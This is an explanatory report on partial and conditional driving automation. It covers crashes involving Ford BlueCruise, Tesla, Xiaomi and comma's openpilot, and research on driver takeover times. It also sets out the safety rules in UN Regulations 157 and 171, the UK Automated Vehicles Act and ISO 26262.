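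Tesla later added monitoring through a cabin camera. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly all its cars on US roads, for a software update meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. Four months later NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had continued to crash.

Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on misuse of Tesla's systems. He cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards on drivers who wear sunglasses or hats, or whose camera is blocked.

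The videos can't show how often drivers sleep at the wheel, because people film and share what is unusual, and some of them may be pranks. But a few genuine videos would be enough to show that the safeguards can fail even when a driver is asleep at motorway speed, which is the easiest case for a monitoring system.

### Evidence on whether monitoring works

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems in March 2024. It rated 11 of the first 14 systems "poor", including BlueCruise, and none "good". Consumer Reports had ranked BlueCruise first among such systems a year earlier. The NTSB describes both organisations' ratings of BlueCruise as favourable compared with its competitors, most of which IIHS also rated "poor". IIHS testers check features, such as whether a system notices a weight on the steering wheel or a driver holding a phone-sized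 object. They do not measure whether cars with better scores crash less.

Alerts change how drivers behave. In a month-long study by the IIHS's Alexandra Mueller and colleagues (2025), drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, and they learned to respond before the warnings escalated. They may have become more attentive, or they may have learned how long they can get away with ignoring the road. The San Antonio driver's glances fit the second explanation better.

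Watching the road may not be enough to prevent a crash either. In test-track experiments by Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car for about half an hour, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When a stationary car or a large bag then appeared in the lane and the automation did not respond, 21 of the drivers hit it while looking straight at it. Some had expected the car to deal with it. A gaze camera could not have detected the problem, which was what these drivers believed about the car, as it was for the Asiana crew.

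Crash statistics so far reveal little about whether monitoring drivers with cameras prevents crashes. IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino (2024) found that Nissans and BMWs with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only collision warnings and emergency braking. But those cars dated from 2013 to 2019 and lacked the newer camera monitoring.

NHTSA's crash reports cannot settle the matter either. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford submitted 35. The difference mostly reflects how well each company finds out about its crashes. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

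The best-supported conclusions are that cameras detect distraction more directly than steering sensors and that alerts bring drivers' eyes back to the road for a while. Camera monitoring and alerts have not yet been proven to prevent crashes. The NTSB also wants systems designed to keep drivers involved, for example by letting them share the steering. George and colleagues found that drivers reacted faster in shared control, which gives this approach some support, but sharing the steering means giving up hands-free driving.

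### Speed limits, braking and the NTSB's recommendations

Ford's software let the Philadelphia driver go 27 mph over the limit. The car had a version of cruise control that reads speed limits from signs and maps, but BlueCruise worked without it. The car did not record whether this feature was on. The NTSB inferred that it was off, because it allows at most 20 mph over the limit, which would still have let her drive through the work zone at 65 mph. A driver could also switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, though neither driver had done so. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, BlueCruise worked at up to 113 mph.

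The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond, which it blamed on distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also on alcohol. The contributing factors it listed were the car's inability to detect the Honda in San Antonio, and the driver's speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to its speed controls in Philadelphia. The NTSB included the flaws in the monitoring in its findings but not in either statement of probable cause. Leaving them out is defensible, since a drunk driver might have ignored better alerts and the San Antonio driver had already heard two. But overreliance was a foreseeable result of a system that steered for miles and accepted a fifth of a second of attention at a time.

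The board made six new recommendations:

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Ford | Warn about accumulated short glances, distinguish the road from a phone in front of it, and time alerts to keep glances away short |
| Ford | Require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, and limit speeding according to the road and the system's abilities |
| NHTSA | Require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems |
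| NHTSA | Require these cars to notify their makers of serious crashes |
| NHTSA | Require them to record what the automation was doing |
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds |

The NTSB cannot enforce these recommendations, and those to Ford cover only new vehicles. It credited Ford with restricting hands-free driving to suitable highways, a safeguard that Tesla's Autopilot lacked in the Key Largo crash. In its explanation to investigators, Ford cited false alarms in braking, which justify caution about automatic braking but not letting a 0.2-second glance reset a timer.

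NHTSA had opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024, and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis of about 129,000 Mach-Es. It has moved more slowly on general rules. The NTSB first asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop monitoring standards with SAE International. In July 2025, NHTSA told the board that SAE had shown little interest but that the agency had the expertise to proceed alone, and it presented early research results that November. Also in 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring cars to record data on partial automation, so the NTSB marked its new recommendation on recording "unacceptable response" from the start. European law already requires distraction warnings in new cars.

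For drivers like the one in Philadelphia, detecting impairment might matter more than monitoring where they look. Congress set a November 2024 deadline for a rule on technology to prevent drunk driving. NHTSA missed it, and in 2025 the agency expected to be analysing public comments until November 2026 and had no date for a rule.

### A driver-assistance kit for older cars

Rules for new cars would not cover a system that owners install themselves. Comma sells a windshield-mounted device that plugs into a car's electronics and runs openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance software. TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that the device works with over 350 car models. On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of about 30,000 of the devices over five crashes. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes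 that killed 3*, reports that the crashes killed three people and injured 11, and that the cars had run into stopped vehicles, as the two Fords did.

Comma's device also monitors drivers with a camera. But its software is open source, so anyone can modify it. NHTSA believes that at least one of the fatal crashes may have involved a modified version, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting. That crash appears to be one in Louisiana in February 2026, in which a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car with its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the Toyota's back seat.

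汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese trade article, rightly cautions that a device can have power without controlling the car. For each crash, NHTSA will have to establish whether openpilot was driving, which version was running, and whether that version still had the original driver monitoring. Investigators of the Ford crashes needed Ford's help to establish whether BlueCruise was driving. If the owner modified the software, the company that sold the device may not know what was running.

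## Ten seconds to take over: cars that let the driver look away

Both Ford drivers were supposed to keep watching the road. In a Level 3 car, the driver may read or watch a film, and has to drive again only when the car issues a transition demand. Outside North America and China, most countries that approve such cars follow the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers "automated lane keeping systems", which do all the driving on a motorway. The first version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023, but a car that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe place to stop.

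### Regulation 157, step by step

1. The driver switches the system on deliberately. It may start only on a road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates the two directions of traffic. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available, the weather must be suitable, and the car must have passed its self-check.
2. While it drives, the car keeps checking that the driver could take over. It needs at least two signs of this from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious movement of the head or body, or a touch on the controls. Without them it gives a warning, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues a transition demand. Unbuckling the belt, or leaving the seat for more than a second, also triggers a demand.
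3. The transition demand combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. The car's own screens stop showing films and games. Within four seconds the demand must become more insistent and include a vibration. The car keeps driving throughout.
4. If the driver has not responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s², on the shoulder if it can reach it and otherwise in its lane.
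5. After stopping, the system switches itself off, and the driver can't use it again until the next time the car is started.

The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before it begins to stop, and a manufacturer may allow longer. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, however, the car may begin to stop immediately.

A driver who falls asleep just after showing the required signs could go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warning and a ten-second transition demand. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost two kilometres before it began to stop. That is acceptable if the software can handle everything on that stretch, as the regulation requires.

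### What counts as taking over

The driver can switch the system off by using its dedicated control while holding the wheel, by steering with more than a set force, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. During a transition demand, holding the wheel is enough if the car also detects that the driver is attentive. The signs of attention can be eyes directed mainly at the road, eyes on the mirrors, or a head turned towards the driving task. The car therefore checks where the driver is looking, as BlueCruise does, but it cannot check what the driver has understood.

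Several of the rules would have prevented problems described earlier. A driver can raise the speed by pressing the accelerator, but the car must still meet the regulation's other requirements, including stopping behind a stationary vehicle. A Level 3 car must not keep steering with its braking suspended, as George McGee's Tesla did at Key Largo. When the system switches off, it must signal that it is off, and it must not drop automatically into a Level 2 mode that keeps steering or holding speed.

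The driver's precedence has limits, though. According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules let the car weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision, and delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. This is a reasonable protection against someone who wakes up and yanks the wheel, but it depends on correct sensor data, as MCAS did.

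### How far the car goes

| Speed | Distance in 3 s | Distance in 10 s | 10 s, then a stop at 4 m/s² | Minimum forward range of the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 50 m | 167 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 130 km/h | 108 m | 361 m | 524 m | 150 m |

The regulation bases the required sensor range on the distance the car needs to stop when braking at 5 m/s². From 130 km/h that is 130 metres, which the car covers in about four seconds. A car that detects a broken-down lorry at that range cannot give the driver ten seconds' notice, so it has to brake for the lorry itself. The ten seconds suit slower changes, such as worsening rain or the end of the motorway. If the car knows about an event in advance, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it, which at 130 km/h means more than half a kilometre ahead.

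So a driver who is slow to take over doesn't have to cause a crash, as long as the car detects that it needs help. The regulation can't guarantee this for failures the car doesn't detect.

### How long drivers take

Christian Gold and colleagues put 32 people in a simulator for *"Take over!"* (2013), and had those in the automated car use a tablet. An accident then blocked the lane, and the car gave either five or seven seconds' warning. Drivers braked or steered after roughly two seconds with the shorter warning and three with the longer one. Those with less time decided faster but generally drove worse. They also checked their surroundings less before acting than people who had been driving by hand.

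These drivers were hurrying to avoid a collision. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied takeovers without an emergency. Twenty-six drivers handed over and resumed control on a simulated motorway, once while watching the system and once while reading a newspaper. The median time to resume control was about 4.6 seconds when watching and 6.1 when reading. Individual times ranged from 2 to almost 26 seconds when watching and from 3 to 21 when reading.

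*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang and colleagues, combined 129 studies. Mean takeover times in the experiments averaged 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task.

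A regulator has to care about the slowest drivers, so the 2.7-second average is not enough to show that ten seconds is generous. It is an average of averages, mostly from experiments that gave people a reason to hurry. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have missed a ten-second limit. In a car approved under Regulation 157, they would have felt it begin to brake and could still have taken over while it slowed. If they had not, it would have stopped on the motorway, which is dangerous but better than an uncontrolled car.

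### Hands first, understanding later

The clock in most of these experiments stops when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Other researchers have measured what comes after, or how long people need to take in a traffic scene at all:

| What the driver has managed | Time | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Hands back on the wheel, for 90 percent of distracted drivers | 6–7 s | Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018) |
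| A first look at the mirror and the speed display, for 90 percent | 12–15 s | Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018) |
| A good picture of where the surrounding cars are | 7–12 s | Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) |
| A good estimate of how fast those cars are moving | 20 s or more | Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) |
| Stable steering | 35–40 s | Merat and colleagues (2014) |

Lu and his co-authors showed 34 people animated traffic clips lasting between one and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road and estimate each car's speed. People placed the cars no more accurately once clips were longer than 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20. Nobody had to drive, and remembering a scene is harder than looking at it, so the figures may overstate the time a driver needs. The results match the order one would expect from Endsley's three levels,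 because a driver who doesn't know the other cars' speeds can't project where they will be.

The regulation gives the driver ten seconds to complete the first row and lets the car stop driving as soon as he has. A driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds, looking straight ahead, has taken over, so he loses the seven seconds in which the car could have kept driving while he looked around. A quick takeover is good in an emergency, but in an ordinary handover it may leave the driver with less understanding of the situation than a slow one. The usual measure in the experiments scores a quick takeover as better in both cases.

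### Phones, sleep and vibrations

Under Regulation 157, the car switches off a film playing on its own screen, but it can't switch off the phone in the driver's hand, and Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices made people slower to take over. Screens meant to help the driver can also distract, as a tablet did during takeovers in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

Sleep is harder to recover from than distraction. Johanna Wörle and colleagues (2020) let people fall asleep in a simulated automated car and then gave them 60 seconds to take over. They took about three seconds longer than when they had been awake. That delay matters much more when a driver has only ten seconds. A driver who has just woken may also be upright with a hand on the wheel and still not be thinking clearly. Under Regulation 157, the availability check is meant to keep drivers from falling asleep, and the car stops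 if that fails. The regulation has no separate test of how alert a driver is after waking.

Vibrations may help drivers keep some awareness of the road while they do something else. In *Buzz Buzz*, a Rice University thesis, Pandey (2021) had people play the game Fruit Ninja in a simulator while the software drove. Some of them felt vibration patterns that represented events on the road. They answered more questions about the traffic correctly than those without the vibrations, played the game about equally well, and looked up at the road less often. That suits a car that needs no supervision, like the Level 4 car Pandey simulated. It is less reassuring at Level 2, because the vibrations would come from the car's own sensors and so could not alert the driver to anything the car had missed.

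The evidence for including vibration in the demand itself is more straightforward. Pandey cites an experiment by Yun and Yang (2020) in which a demand that combined sight, sound and touch worked best and a purely visual one worked worst. That supports the regulation's requirement to add a vibration within four seconds.

### The user-in-charge in British law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driving seat the legal status of "user-in-charge" while an authorised feature is engaged and they aren't driving.

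| Stage | Who answers for the way the car drives | What the person in the seat has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Feature engaged, no demand | The company behind the feature | Stay fit to drive and able to respond |
| Transition demand, time still running | The company | Prepare to take control |
| Person has taken control | The person | Drive like anyone else |
| Time has run out without a takeover | The person loses the immunity, but the car must still deal with the situation safely | Take control |

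The immunity covers offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user-in-charge keeps a driver's other duties, including insurance and the condition of the car. The Act does not set a number of seconds for taking over. A feature can be authorised only if people will notice its demands to take over and have long enough to prepare, and if the car drives safely in the meantime and can handle the situation when nobody responds.

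This division of responsibility is fairer than the one at Level 2, because nobody has to answer for driving they were told they needn't watch. Two difficulties remain. Someone who sleeps through the demand becomes responsible when the time runs out but can't act, so the law depends on the car stopping safely. Someone who takes the wheel after three seconds becomes liable as the driver, though she may not yet know how fast the car behind her is approaching. Both the law and the experiments on awareness give her a reason to spend most of the transition period looking around before she touches the controls.

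Until the Act's full system is in place, the older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 provides an insurance framework but no immunity from prosecution. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* says that cars approved under Regulation 157 for use in the UK "should meet the threshold of self-driving" and so join the government's list under the 2018 Act, after a case-by-case review.

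### The Xiaomi SU7: a takeover within a second

A supervised car owes its driver no such notice. On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling on an expressway in Anhui province, China, with the company's Level 2 motorway assistant, Navigate on Autopilot, switched on. Roadworks had closed its side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car hit a concrete barrier, and the three students inside died. Xiaomi published this timeline three days later:

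| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assistant switched on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Alert to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead, and the car starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31 percent |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1 degree right, brake pedal 38 percent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier, after a last recorded speed of about 97 km/h |

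The warning came two to four seconds before the impact. At those speeds, the car was then roughly 60 to 120 metres from the barrier. A driver who took a second to react and then braked as hard as the tyres allowed would have needed nearly 100 metres to stop, so stopping was either impossible or barely possible, depending on which end of the range is right.

By the measure used in most experiments, this was an excellent takeover, because the driver acted within about a second. She may have seen the barrier before the car warned her. Her controls worked and the car responded to her inputs, but she did not have enough time to avoid the crash. The log records the car as under manual control when it crashed, which is accurate but would badly mislead anyone who read only the last line.

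The timeline comes from Xiaomi, which said it had given the data to the police. The clearest official finding came in September 2025, when China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 SU7s because the motorway assistant might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle certain extreme situations. Xiaomi corrected the problem with a software update. That description fits a closed lane at night, but the regulator's notice did not give the cause of the crash in Anhui. The industry ministry had already told carmakers in April 2025 not to advertise assistance as autonomous driving and to test software updates properly before releasing them.

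### Taking turns or steering together

Xiaomi's assistant and Regulation 157 both use traded control, in which the software and the driver take turns driving. The alternative is shared control, in which both act on the steering wheel at once, so the driver can feel the software's push and follow or resist it.

Three Dutch researchers, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, debated shared versus traded control in front of their students for ten years. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022) presents their arguments. One of them defends shared control as a remedy for the known problems of automation, another prefers traded control, and at the end they look for common ground.

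Supporters of shared control argue that a driver whose hands are on a moving wheel stays involved in the driving and can feel when the software does something odd. Abbink argues that shared control need not improve ordinary driving, because its purpose is to let people catch the automation's errors. The faster reactions that George and colleagues measured under shared control support him. In an earlier experiment by Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), thirty-two drivers kept closer to the middle of the lane with continuous guidance on the wheel. But when the guidance stopped without warning, their steering got worse for a short time, so people can come to rely on the guidance even when their hands are on the wheel.

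Critics of shared control reply that it improves little on manual driving, as de Winter and Dimitra Dodou argued in 2011. An experiment by Timo Melman and colleagues (2017) also suggested that guidance through the steering wheel may encourage drivers to go faster. Traded control has better evidence from real roads, if it includes automatic emergency braking, as de Winter and colleagues think it does. Cars with emergency braking have about half as many rear-end crashes as similar cars without it. But this is weak evidence about Level 3, because emergency braking takes control from a driver who is making a mistake, while Level 3 hands control to a driver who has been doing something else.

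Two common criticisms of traded control, that it reduces drivers' awareness and erodes their manual skill, have less evidence behind them than critics suggest. De Winter and colleagues note that automation can improve awareness of the traffic if drivers have a reason to stay attentive, because it frees their eyes and minds. They also found little experimental proof that operators lose manual skill by using automation. In a 1958 laboratory study, people who returned to a tracking task after one or two years performed worse mainly in the first 15 minutes. That is encouraging for skill in general, but not for a driver who has only ten seconds to take over.

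They agree that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. This fits Regulation 157, which confines traded control to the simplest roads. But in Anhui, a few barriers made a simple motorway complicated within seconds, which shows the difficulty with choosing by type of road. Researchers had run at least 129 experiments on takeover times by 2019, but de Winter and colleagues could cite only a few that compared shared and traded control directly.

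Sharing control requires the driver's hands on the wheel and attention on the road, so it cannot replace Level 3 for someone who wants to read, but it could improve the handover. Regulation 157 already allows a car to keep helping with the steering after the system switches off, gradually reducing its help as the driver readjusts. Drivers in Merat's experiment needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily, which gives manufacturers a good reason to use that option.

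### Carmakers go back to supervised driving

Few people can buy such a car in late 2026. Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the first to sell Level 3 cars in Europe, but both have dropped Level 3 for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade report.

| Maker | Position on Level 3 in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Withdrawn for now |
| BMW | Not offered on the revised 7 Series, development continues |
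| Stellantis | Announced in February 2025, then shelved before any sale |
| General Motors | Promised first for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ |

*BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW blames weak demand. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* attributes Mercedes' decision to technology that proved too limited for real conditions. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese report on all three European makers, adds another reason, the cost of taking responsibility. A company that lets drivers look away has to prove that its car can handle rare situations, and it bears more of the legal risk if the car can't.

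China has cautiously moved the other way. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 models for trials on designated roads, one from Changan at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

Mercedes is replacing its Level 3 system with one that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. According to Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, it will launch in Germany at the end of 2026 and in the United States during 2027. Mercedes probably made the change more because the new system will be useful on far more journeys than because of any worry about takeovers. But drivers must again watch for trouble themselves and always be ready to take over, at higher speeds than Mercedes' Level 3 system ever reached and without a guaranteed ten seconds to respond.

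In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation on July 30. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months. The FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

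General Motors has announced the largest plan. After the Escalade IQ, it intends to put "eyes-off" driving in its full-size SUVs and pickups and then in crossovers, though it gave no date for these (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) describes them as GM's best-selling and most profitable vehicles, so the plan would take Level 3 well beyond luxury saloons. The United States has no federal counterpart to Regulation 157, so GM is largely free to decide how long its cars will wait for a driver to respond.

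## UN Regulation 171 and the European approval of Tesla's system

Mercedes-Benz and BMW have gone back to supervised systems, which come under a different UN rule from Level 3 cars. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", the UN's name for Level 2. It took effect in September 2024, and 61 parties to the underlying agreement apply it, according to *UN R171* (2025) from the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. In April 2026 the Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) under an exemption for technology that doesn't fit Europe's common rules. EU governments may vote on December 15 on whether to allow the system across the bloc.

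### The driver is always in charge

Regulation 171 defines dynamic control as the real-time work of moving the vehicle. This includes steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. While the system is on, the driver, not the car or its maker, remains responsible for dynamic control, however much of it the car performs. The system must not limit the driver's ability to intervene.

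The introduction to UN Regulation 171 warns that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. The regulation requires the car to monitor the driver, but acknowledges that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

The regulation defines driver disengagement as "the system's determination" that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. Disengagement therefore depends on the software's judgment rather than the driver's actual state. Under this definition, a driver who is lost in thought with his eyes on the road is not disengaged. The Ford driver in Philadelphia was not disengaged either, because the software classified his gaze as on the windshield.

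An override is any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering. What happens next depends on the control:

| Driver's action | Required response |
|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | The system gives up speed control and resumes only after a separate action by the driver |
| Accelerates harder than the system | The system gives up speed control, then resumes it when the driver eases off |
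| Steers | The driver's steering prevails, and needs a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg |
| Switches the system off | No other system may automatically start steering or holding the speed |

The accelerator rule permits what George McGee's Tesla did at Key Largo, where the car kept steering while he suspended the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. Other rules in Regulation 171 would have helped him more, because they require the car to track the driver's eyes and prohibit the assistance system from disabling automatic emergency braking. A separate UN regulation governs when pressing the accelerator may interrupt that braking.

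### Off, stand-by and active

| Mode | What it means |
|---|---|
| Off | The system cannot assist |
| On, active | The system is within its limits and is helping to drive |
| On, stand-by, passive | The system is not helping, but nothing prevents it from starting |
| On, stand-by, inactive | The system is not helping and cannot start, because it is outside its limits or some other condition is not met |

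The car must show the driver whether the system is active or on stand-by, and the indication must look different from that of any Level 3 system in the same car. Asaf Degani would have seen from such a display that his cruise control was still on. But the system may stay in active mode during an override, and the list of required messages doesn't include one for an override in progress. A driver could therefore see "active" on the screen while his foot on the accelerator was keeping the car from slowing down.

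The wording of each requirement determines how strictly it applies. If the system "shall" do something, it must always do it. If it "shall aim to", it may sometimes fail. If it "shall be designed to", the authority mostly examines the design, because driving tests alone can't show whether the requirement is met. The system "shall" be capable of detecting a blocked or misaligned sensor, but it "shall aim to" detect that it has reached the limits of what it was designed for. The regulation lists fog, mist and poor light as possible limits, so the American investigation of Tesla's cameras in glare and fog concerns a kind of failure covered by the less strict "shall aim to". If a car cannot detect one of its limits, the manufacturer must document this and convince the authority that the car is safe anyway.

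### From the first warning to the final stop

The 2024 version of the regulation expects drivers to keep both their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away or lets go must get these warnings, counting from the moment he does so:

| Latest moment for | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road |
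| Stronger request, with a sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Instruction to take control at once | 13 s | |
| Start of the automatic stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 metres in 18 seconds. This wait is more dangerous than the ten-second wait in a Level 3 car, because Level 3 software has to be able to handle the road by itself in the meantime. To stop, the car uses a function defined in older UN rules. A system that can propose lane changes must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway when possible and safe. A driver who lets the car reach this stage more than once can't use the system again until the car is restarted.

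The driver counts as attentive again after looking at the road for long enough, which must be at least 200 milliseconds. The timer in Ford's BlueCruise reset after the same interval. The regulation also requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances, and suggests either demanding a longer look at the road or warning the driver immediately. Manufacturers choose the strategy, so a driver who behaved like the one in San Antonio might get an early warning in one approved car and none in another.

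### How engineers rate controllability

The regulation defines controllability as the likelihood that someone can still prevent harm once a hazard has arisen, but it sets no minimum for that likelihood. Whatever the system does, including failing or switching itself off, must remain controllable for a driver with a realistic reaction time. Manufacturers can achieve this, for example, by limiting how hard the system steers or by keeping the car further from the edge of its lane.

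Engineers usually turn to ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a car's electronics and software. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone (S0 to S3), how often drivers are in the situation where it matters (E0 to E4), and how many people could avoid the harm:

| Class | Share of drivers or other road users who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone |
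| C1 | At least 99 percent |
| C2 | At least 90 percent |
| C3 | Less than 90 percent |

The three ratings determine how rigorously the company must develop and test the part, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. Suppose a fault could make the steering turn sharply at motorway speed. The fault could kill someone (S3), people drive on motorways often (E4), and few drivers could correct it (C3), so the steering falls under level D. If the engineers limit the steering force so that 99 percent of drivers could hold the car in its lane, the hazard moves to C1 and the requirement drops to level B. Optimistic assumptions about drivers therefore lower the standard the software has to meet, much as Boeing's assumptions about pilots lowered the hazard class of MCAS.

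Companies can test these ratings on ordinary drivers, as follows:

1. They recruit people who are not test drivers and do not tell them that a fault is coming.
2. They decide beforehand what counts as success, such as staying in the lane.
3. They trigger the fault on a test track or in a simulator.
4. They count only each person's first encounter with it, because people who have met a fault once expect another.

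If a share *p* of all drivers can control the fault, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all succeed is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 20, that is about 4 percent. If all 20 drivers succeed, that is therefore good evidence that at least 85 percent of drivers can control the fault, and ISO 26262 accepts it as support for class C2. Showing 90 percent with similar confidence would take 29 successes in a row, and showing 99 percent would take 299. Few companies will run 299 trials for one fault, so a C1 rating usually depends on expert judgement.

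In Trent Victor's test-track experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers (72 percent) avoided the obstacle that their car did not respond to. That rate would be C3 under ISO 26262, even though the drivers had reminders to keep watching the road. Strictly, ISO 26262 does not cover this case, because nothing in the car was broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but interpret the road incorrectly. Neither kind of trial can easily show what drivers will do after a year of uneventful supervision.

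### What an approval authority checks

Before approval, the national authority audits the manufacturer's documents, tests the car on a track and drives it in traffic in at least one country where the system will operate. After approval, the authority relies on the manufacturer's reports.

In the audit, the manufacturer has to explain how the system could cause harm through faults, misreading its surroundings and foreseeable misuse. The authority chooses some of these hazards to examine and simulates a fault in at least one component. It also audits how the company manages safety.

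For the track tests, the manufacturer declares the highest speed at which the car can avoid each kind of collision without the driver's help. The targets include a stationary car, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. In one test, a car ahead at 50 km/h changes lanes three seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, revealing it to the test car, which is travelling at 70 km/h. The Philadelphia crash may have begun in a similar way, at higher speeds. Under this requirement, Ford would also have had to declare the speed above which its system did not slow for stationary cars, a figure the owner's manual left out.

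The car has to succeed in two runs, with a third allowed if it fails one of the first two. A car that avoids the collision 90 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of passing, but one that avoids it only 70 percent of the time still has a 78 percent chance, so the runs alone can't confirm the manufacturer's declaration. The manufacturer must also supply evidence that the car succeeds in at least 90 percent of such tests, and the authority has to vary the conditions.

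The driver may not correct the steering during these tests, because they are meant to measure the car. To assess the driver's part, the authority checks the warnings and some scenarios in which the driver has to step in. But the regulation's test procedures include no trial with ordinary drivers and set no pass mark for them, which is a serious gap because the system's safety depends on its driver.

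Once cars are on the road, the manufacturer must promptly notify the authority of any crash it learns of that set off an airbag or caused an injury needing medical attention, if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. It must also report at least once a year on how often cars stopped because the driver did not respond, how often the system switched itself off, and how far people drove with a set speed above the limit. Authorities could learn a great deal from these figures about how drivers supervise the system in everyday use. However, a manufacturer can report only the crashes it learns of, and Ford learned of one from an owners' forum. A later supplement, which GlobalAutoRegs records as passing by 41 votes to none, gives authorities guidance on sharing incident information through a common database.

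### Manoeuvres that the car begins itself

Under the 2024 text, the driver must command or confirm a lane change or turn. The drafters left blank the detailed rules for manoeuvres the system begins by itself and for hands-off driving. Later versions fill these gaps. The responsible UN working party supported the most recent version, the 02 series of amendments, in January 2026, and the UN's vehicle forum adopted it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). On the usual timetable, it would take effect in early 2027.

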